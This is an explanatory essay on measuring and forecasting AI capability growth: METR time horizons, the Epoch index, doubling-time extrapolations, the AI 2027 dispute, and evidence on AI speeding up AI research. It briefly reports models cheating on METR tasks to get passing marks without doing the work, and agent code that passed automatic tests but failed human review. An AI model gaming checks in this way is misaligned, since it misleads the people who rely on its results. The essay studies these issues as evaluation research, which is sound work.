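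The 80% horizons give some reason for caution too. An early version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that they were about five times shorter than the 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5, they were nearly eleven times shorter. Readers of the forum post on METR's results noticed that Opus 4.6 had jumped ahead of the existing trend at 50% but stayed close to the trend at 80%, and some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figures. By Naam's reading of METR's chart, Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80%, so there was some progress at the higher success rate as well.

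### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Most of the tasks behind the original results had taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR has measured human completion times for only five of them. It regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable on this suite, so it gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

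A shortage of long tasks had distorted results even before this. *How to game the METR plot* examines Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. But its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole curve down. That range had only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon considerably by training it on a few such contests, without making it better at much else.

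In June 2026, the estimated 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR scored cheating, meaning attempts in which the model got a passing mark without doing the task as intended. The estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring, and METR did not consider these figures robust. If cheating counts as success, a strong model has so few failures that the fitted curve can put its horizon far beyond the longest task in the suite. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon also depends on how often the model cheats, and the model gets no credit for tasks it could have done without cheating.

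Marcus argues that Mythos hasn't "broken" the graph, since METR could simply require 80% or 95% success. He is partly right, because a four-hour horizon at 80% success is well within the range of METR's task lengths. But a higher bar makes the result more sensitive to faulty tasks and to the occasional short task that a model can't do, and it doesn't measure what a model can sometimes achieve over several weeks. METR needed longer tasks to measure that. In March, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she doubted her colleagues could create enough software tasks of the same kind to keep up with the agents' true horizons.

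### METR's update of November 2026

METR published its next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The researchers tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. They added tasks they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming.

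In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing tests is part of METR's research, so this is fairly direct evidence that models still lacked some of the judgement a researcher needs. The evidence is weaker the more often the same staff would reject tests designed by people. In another judgement task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised how the field evaluates agents, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

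One likely reason for the gap is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well if a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to judgements that take a long time to check, such as the choice of a research direction.

Longer tasks let METR test stronger models, but they also make it rely more on its estimates of how long people take. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin had already objected that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were all slower than typical engineers by the same factor, every model's time horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate would not change.

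ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this objection on METR's data, allowing for the small number of human attempts, for failed attempts, and for tasks whose times METR had estimated because nobody completed them. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. Including people's failed attempts made them 28% to 47% longer, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed more time than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

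He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons of recent models would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. So the data support the trend better than the hour estimate for any one model, at least on software tasks that a program can score.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has developed a yardstick that does not need human times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, combined from its results on many benchmarks. A simple average would not work, because companies test their models on different benchmarks and 60% on a hard one may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. In its usual form:

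expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together by finding the values that best fit all the available scores.

Suppose that *a* is 1 for two benchmarks and that model A scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second. The second benchmark must then be about 2 units harder. If model B has been tested only on the second and scores 50% on it, B must be about 2 units more capable than A, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the first. The index can therefore compare GPT-4 with models that have never been tested on the same benchmarks, provided that enough models in between have been tested on both old and new ones.

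Epoch's scale has arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and more than a year later Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only four points higher. OpenAI's o1 reached 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026.

Astra's lead over GPT-5 works out to a gain of about 16 points a year. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two rates cover different periods, so they don't show that OpenAI was improving faster than the rest of the field.

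Only differences between scores are meaningful. On any given benchmark, an extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor wherever on the scale it falls. A score of 150 therefore does not mean that a model is 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C. No score corresponds to the ability to do a particular job, and two models with the same score may be good at different things.

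Forecasters have nonetheless tried to convert points into hours. Naam writes that, among the models METR measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five extra points. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar conversion using Anthropic's own version of the index and estimated that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. To estimate horizons above the ceiling of METR's suite, such conversions assume that the old relationship still holds there, but there are hardly any reliable horizons in that range to check it against.

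Progress did speed up at the same time on both measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. For the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best-fitting curve had a break at the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

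This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Epoch found the acceleration in measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where training with automatic checks works best. A fourth index, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Its results also begin only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch could easily have missed a change in the trend.

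## Extending the trend to a date

To turn a time horizon into a forecast, a forecaster has to assume how quickly it will go on growing. If every doubling takes equally long, the date is:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, takes 3.8 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4.

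| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's results since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Rate often quoted in late 2026 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 131 days | METR's results since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | METR's results since 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

In January 2026, METR calculated the three rates in days. According to Newsroom America, the rate on METR's chart before the November update was four months.

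The earliest date can almost be checked already. If horizons had doubled every 89 days since Opus 4.6, the best model would have had a horizon of about 113 hours on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results. Doubling every four months would have given 62 hours, and doubling every 196 days would have given 33. The results found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, which is consistent with all three rates, so they don't show whether the January date is right. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours would favour the slowest rate if he meant 50% success, but it depends on his uncertain conversion from index scores.

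METR fitted the 89-day trend before its correction of March 2026, which the 12-hour figure used here already includes. A penalty on steep curves had made the fitted curves too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models (METR, 2026). Correcting the trend would probably change it little. At one doubling every 89 days, there are about seven doublings between early 2024 and late 2025, and lowering the last horizon by 20% removes only a third of one. The doubling time would become roughly 93 days, and the January date would move by about two weeks.

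For the same reason, errors in the present horizon have a limited effect on the date. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings. An error of that size shifts the date by three and a half months at the fastest rate and by nearly eight months at the slowest.

The formula also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for tasks longer than half an hour, difficulty rises roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. But METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not test task lengths of a month or a year.

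### How far back to fit the trend

The choice of starting year matters so much because growth was not steady. Some of the apparent speed-up came from a change in METR's test tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old task suite and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considered the new suite better but thought the mix of difficulty had probably changed slightly.

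Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how much the choice of trend matters. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours. By the end of the year, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours and the 89-day trend about 110. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she forecast 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend, and gave 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks after her forecast, and its horizon was already half of what she had expected for December.

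Epoch AI found a break in the trend when reasoning models arrived, which matters for this choice. Its researchers compared eight curves, ranging from steady growth to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. For METR's horizons, they fitted each curve to results up to January 2024, measured its error on the later ones, then added one more result and repeated. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

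If the break is real, a fit that starts in 2019 mixes an old trend with a new one and will predict dates that are too late. A fit that starts in 2024 will predict dates that are too early, because it includes the one-off jump from the arrival of reasoning models in the continuing growth rate. Starting after the jump avoids both problems. From o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to GPT-5.2's 6 hours a year later, the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months. Ending with Opus 4.6 two months later gives 3.4 months. Four months is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the doubling time, though a single model can still change it noticeably.

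Epoch's test is inconclusive because several accelerating curves did almost as well and the researchers could not estimate the growth rate precisely. The test's six-month span is also much shorter than the time left until a one-year horizon on most of the trends in the table. Curves that give similar predictions for next summer can differ by years on when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours.

The recent rate may not last either. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth sped up because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large part of their compute. Even a temporary speed-up would permanently bring the dates forward. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would make horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months, a gain equal to two extra years at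 the slower rate. If the 89-day rate lasted until the end of 2026 and the 196-day rate then returned, the horizon would reach a working year in December 2028.

### Why a month or a year of work

METR's data do not show that AI research becomes automatic at 167 or 2,000 hours. The usual argument for such a target is that long projects require people to plan, divide up the work, notice mistakes and change course. An AI that could do this for a year of software or machine-learning work would have many of the skills that companies hire researchers for.

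But METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. Research also involves deciding which projects are worth doing, which these tasks don't test. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. An AI with a one-year horizon on these tasks could therefore still be unable to do much of a researcher's job.

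The target can also be too demanding. METR counts a task as long only if people couldn't easily divide it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Much of a researcher's month consists of shorter pieces of work, and AI could take over many of them without having a one-month horizon.

Forecasters set widely different targets. In the AI Futures Project's later model, the median requirement for an Automated Coder (AC) is a horizon of 125 working years, presumably to allow for the difference between tidy test tasks and real engineering. The builder of a rival model argued that 14 years could be enough, based on guesses about how quickly AI was taking over the work. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 125 years in November 2030 and 14 years about a year earlier. A ninefold difference in the target therefore moves the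 date only moderately, as long as growth remains exponential.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% has a similar effect. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which puts it 3.4 doublings behind its 50% horizon. If both grow at the same rate, as they roughly have in the long run, the dates become:

| Doubling time | One working month at 80% | One working year at 80% |
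|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | June 2028 | September 2029 |
| 196 days | December 2029 | November 2031 |

The higher bar therefore delays each date by 10 to 22 months. The delay is uncertain because the gap between the two horizons depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because the fitted curve became steeper.

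A forecaster could start from real research instead of METR's tasks. Naam puts the 80% horizon on such work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. OpenAI estimated that success rates on its own research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve passes through the middle of both ranges, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. At that rate it would reach a working month in the spring of 2029 and a working year in late 2030.

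This rough calculation, based on two groups of tasks at one company, suggests that AI performance on real research lagged well behind performance on METR's tests but was still improving quickly at the 50% success level. At the 80% level, Naam finds much slower growth between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, so forecasts that require dependable agents should have later dates.

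### What happens if each doubling is faster

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that the first takes *D* and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time is then:

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = *D* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*D*

Infinitely many doublings therefore take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in June 2029. The next table starts from Opus 4.6 and varies only how the doubling time changes.

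| Target | Each doubling 10% slower | All doublings 4 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | July 2027 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| One working year | Mid-2029 | July 2028 | November 2027 |
| 125 working years | November 2035 | November 2030 | September 2028 |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the forecast date for a one-month horizon, but it moves the date for a 125-year horizon by more than seven years. The curves would still be difficult to tell apart over the next few months.

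The AI Futures Project gives two main reasons to expect faster doublings. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doublings can never reach in finite time. It follows that growth must become superexponential at some point if such an AI is ever built, but not that it already has, or that it will before AI can automate research. The second reason is that going from a one-minute horizon to two minutes may require new specialist knowledge, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires more of the same planning and error correction. Those skills apply to many long tasks at once, so improving them could lengthen the horizon a great deal.

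METR uses an exponential because it fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because it saw no slowdown, and without a slowdown, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to describe the past with an exponential, but they don't rule out a change in the trend. A later statistical reanalysis of METR's newer suite, with models up to GPT-5.2, compared a steady trend, two accelerating trends and one that levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well, but the one that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month.

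### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The timeline model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend, with a 45% weight on superexponential growth.

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Titotal argued that the assumption of superexponential growth had little support from theory or measurement, and that many different curves fitted METR's points but led to quite different futures. Titotal also objected that the model, when run backwards, matched neither past horizons nor plausible past rates of AI research, and that the data had too little influence on the result.

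That last complaint follows from the arithmetic of shrinking doublings. Suppose Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 seconds instead of 12 hours. With steady four-month doublings, the horizon would reach a working year almost four years later than it would from 12 hours. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is only about 13 months. A forecaster could be wrong about present AI by a factor of 3,600 and still get a date in the same few years, because the chosen curve limits how long the whole process can take.

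Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project, which paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing one error, in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI-assisted research, moved the median date back by about nine months. The team then made further corrections, some prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median for the method based on METR's trend from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Lifland also apologised that the team had publicised the forecast with a graph whose curve did not come from the full model.

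The team blamed the poor match with the past largely on the coding error. After they fixed the error, the superexponential version matched past horizons much better, though the exponential version did worse. They admitted the better match was luck, because they hadn't run the test before publishing. They agreed that many curves could fit the data, but thought an imperfect model was better than intuition alone. They also thought they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%.

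So titotal was right about the errors and about how little the data constrain the curve, and the corrections changed the forecast by more than two years. The critique did not show that a superhuman coder in 2027 was implausible, since 30% is still a substantial chance. It also left open whether growth will be superexponential. In a later comment, titotal pointed out that with the model's median settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, although a company's compute, data and staff would barely change in that time. A person who took on a far longer project would spend years learning, and the nearest equivalent for an AI is training a new model. This is a strong objection to the far end of the curve, so it matters little if the target horizon is a month but a good deal if it is 125 years, where each doubling in the 10% example would take only about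 four weeks.

Results over the following months were mixed. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 20 for the best earlier models. Someone replied that the superexponential line in a graph from *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would match it by then. None did. In November, Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. But by Naam's reading, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours on the newer suite in early 2026. The line was therefore far too high for December 2025, though it reached four hours only a few months early.

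The AI Futures Project's later model has the same sensitivity through a parameter called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or stays equally hard. The person who built the rival model estimates that changing this one number can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date comes from a value of 1, which means equally hard doublings. It is much later than the constant-rate dates above because the model ties horizons to effective compute instead of the calendar, so horizons grow more slowly whenever effective compute does.

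The same critic suspected that time horizons were too poorly defined to settle this number, and that measuring uplift, the factor by which AI raises its users' output, would narrow the range. The critic reasoned that if uplift was already noticeable in early 2026 and had been negligible about a year before, automation must be advancing too quickly for a date as late as 2049 to be likely. A member of the AI Futures Project was sceptical because so little was known about uplift at the time. Both still thought that by the end of 2026 uplift could plausibly be a better basis for forecasts than the time horizon.

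## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Evidence about uplift, which is how much more AI companies' staff get done by using AI, was scarce when the two modellers had that exchange. AI companies, METR and individual researchers published a good deal more during 2026, but much of it measures other things. Companies often report how much of their code AI writes, yet AI could write all of it without making anybody faster if staff spent the time they saved on checking it. Forecasts of dates depend more directly on the pace of progress, which is how quickly models' capabilities improve compared with a stated past period. Staff could get twice as much done without better models arriving twice as soon.

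### Why faster coding can do little for research

Suppose a research project takes ten working days, half of them spent coding and half on everything else, such as choosing what to test and making sense of the results. AI then makes the coding eight times faster and leaves the other work alone. The coding shrinks from five days to about 0.6, so the project takes 5.6 days and the researcher works only 1.8 times as fast. In general:

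overall speed-up = 1 / (*s* / *g* + 1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of time that coding used to take and *g* is the speed-up in coding. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed, because the other five days of work would remain. If coding had taken up a fifth of the time, the eightfold speed-up in coding would make the researcher only 1.2 times as fast overall.

The company as a whole gains even less, because researchers need compute for their experiments and working faster doesn't give them more of it. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's paper on time horizons, uses Greenblatt's rough formula, in which research speed equals researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power of 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 1.8 makes research about 1.4 times as fast. Capabilities may improve by even less, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries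 first and later ones take more work.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) quotes an Anthropic researcher who had seen promising directions emerge because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. Fast coding had partly replaced careful thought about which idea to try.

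### How much of the work AI does

Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. This share is a poor measure of speed because it leaves out the time staff spend instructing the AI and reviewing its code. It also rises when AI writes code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more of the research process. The company rates each kind of work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI does everything by itself). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at this level rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area. About 30,000 agents were running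 at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

Nobody can turn the index into a speed-up, because people still supervise the tasks that AI leads, and AI helps with most of the others. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work would take 74% of the old time, and research would go 1.35 times as fast. The jump within six months is also hard to interpret. Work counts only once AI can do most of it, so a modest improvement across many tasks could make a lot of them count at once. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such ratings, and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

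OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people direct it and set the priorities. In October, however, OpenAI estimated that the system would still fail at most tasks that take a full working day. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI also claims strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. The intern system may save researchers time, but OpenAI's claim doesn't show how much sooner better models will arrive.

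### Developers' estimates of their own uplift

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2025) reported that tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*.

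METR could not fully explain why the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared AI to a button that has a tiny chance of solving the whole problem, and said it is more fun to keep pressing the button than to do the work. METR also ran an agent by itself on a few of the tasks. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review, so a developer who relied on the tests could easily have thought the job was done.

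Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown itself is poor evidence about late 2026. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. The 95% confidence intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both included no effect.

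These estimates are probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks in case METR assigned them to be done without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. As a result, the trial missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers could not say how long a task took because they did other work while their agents ran. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that the trial provided very little evidence of how much.

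Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

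The 2025 trial is not enough to dismiss the 12-fold claim. Developers in the trial thought AI had cut their time by about a fifth when it had added about a fifth, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. An error of that size would reduce the 12-fold claim to 8-fold. But people who have stopped working without AI have little idea how long their tasks would take by hand, so their error could be much larger now. They may also count work they would never have done by hand. A tool that would have taken a researcher a month to write looks like a huge gain, even if it was barely worth an afternoon's work. By Greenblatt's formula, a real 12-fold uplift for every researcher would make research 3.9 times as fast, about twice the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

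METR had already objected to this sort of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and how the company framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

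### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by using data on output. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. In the fixed-proportions example above, people still had to do all the other work on every project, so they could finish at most twice as many projects and use at most twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore means that researchers changed how they work, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old.

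Kwa started with a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work:

researcher uplift = *M*^*β*

If code output grows eightfold and researchers spent half their time coding before AI, the uplift is 2.8. Varying how easily code can replace other work hardly changed the result.

| Code can replace other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
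|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately well | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also free most of their time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour would explain the same output.

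The result is much more sensitive to errors in *β*, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values people he asked found reasonable. In the basic model, a value of 0.3 would give an uplift of 1.9, and 0.7 would give 4.3. The eightfold figure is also doubtful, because AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with the code that matters most. Researchers might also be writing programs that add little to their research. At METR, Kwa had seen colleagues use AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

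Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift was about 2.5, not counting any help with work other than coding. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, and although Claude had checked his mathematics, no person besides Kwa had. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, an uplift of 2.8 makes it about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

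### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, and figures for training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's account of this access and its main findings.

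The most important public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its analysis included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies the model), and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out particular models, and Rodriguez reports that almost every version showed progress about twice as fast as before.

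METR also based its overall judgement on the interviews and on evidence it could not publish. It concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, which would mean between just under four months and two years of extra progress per year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

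According to thezvi, the finding surprised METR's researchers, who had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The index covers only tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Judgement was the weak point of public models in METR's November tests. If judgement has improved more slowly than coding, researchers may soon spend most of their time on the work where AI helps least. But the index may also miss some real gains. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's progress on mathematics scores has barely sped up, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

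### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8 and everything else about 0.2.

METR, which had seen the figures, was confident that the acceleration did not come from growth in training compute. Anthropic was already training its models with ever more compute before October 2025, so compute could explain the faster rise in scores only if it had started growing faster too. METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. It also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since.

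The timing seems to give METR's explanation some support, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. However, AECI measures how capable Claude is, so a breakthrough that made Claude much better at coding would raise the index at the same moment, even if nobody at Anthropic used Claude for research. The interviews are stronger evidence, because staff described particular ways AI had sped up their work. They told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did little research by itself, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

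Kwa also estimated, from code output, that research is about 1.8 times as fast. The agreement is encouraging because he used different data, but his estimate was for the second quarter and METR's was for October. His estimate also depends on exponents that are rough guesses. For both reasons, the agreement doesn't confirm the figure to the nearest tenth.

### Objections to the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the benchmark scores could reflect a one-off jump instead of a lasting change in speed. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to bring such jumps. If an index normally gains 10 points a year and one unusually large model adds an extra 6, that year's 16-point gain looks like growth at 1.6 times the old rate, although the underlying rate hasn't changed. After allowing for a jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4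 times as fast as before.

Ord's estimate falls just below METR's 95% interval for the index but within the wider range that METR considered plausible. The 95% interval mostly reflects noise around the chosen trend and can't rule out a trend of a different shape. The models trained after Mythos are the best test of his idea, because if he is right, growth should have returned to its old rate after the jump. thezvi accepts that a single step at Mythos could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. That seems too confident, because there are only three unreleased models, all finished within a few months. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic had allowed it to publish.

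Other companies' results raise another doubt. On Epoch's own index, the best public scores since GPT-5 have risen barely faster than the trend since late 2024. If Anthropic doubled its pace, it must have been catching up with its rivals, or its newest models must be well ahead of anything the public has seen. Catching up is easier than leading because competitors have already shown what is possible. METR acknowledged that catching up could explain the result, and also suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its models less closely to the tests than other companies had.

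METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was a third higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 times. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to look for this kind of problem. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. Still, METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable one for OpenAI or Google.

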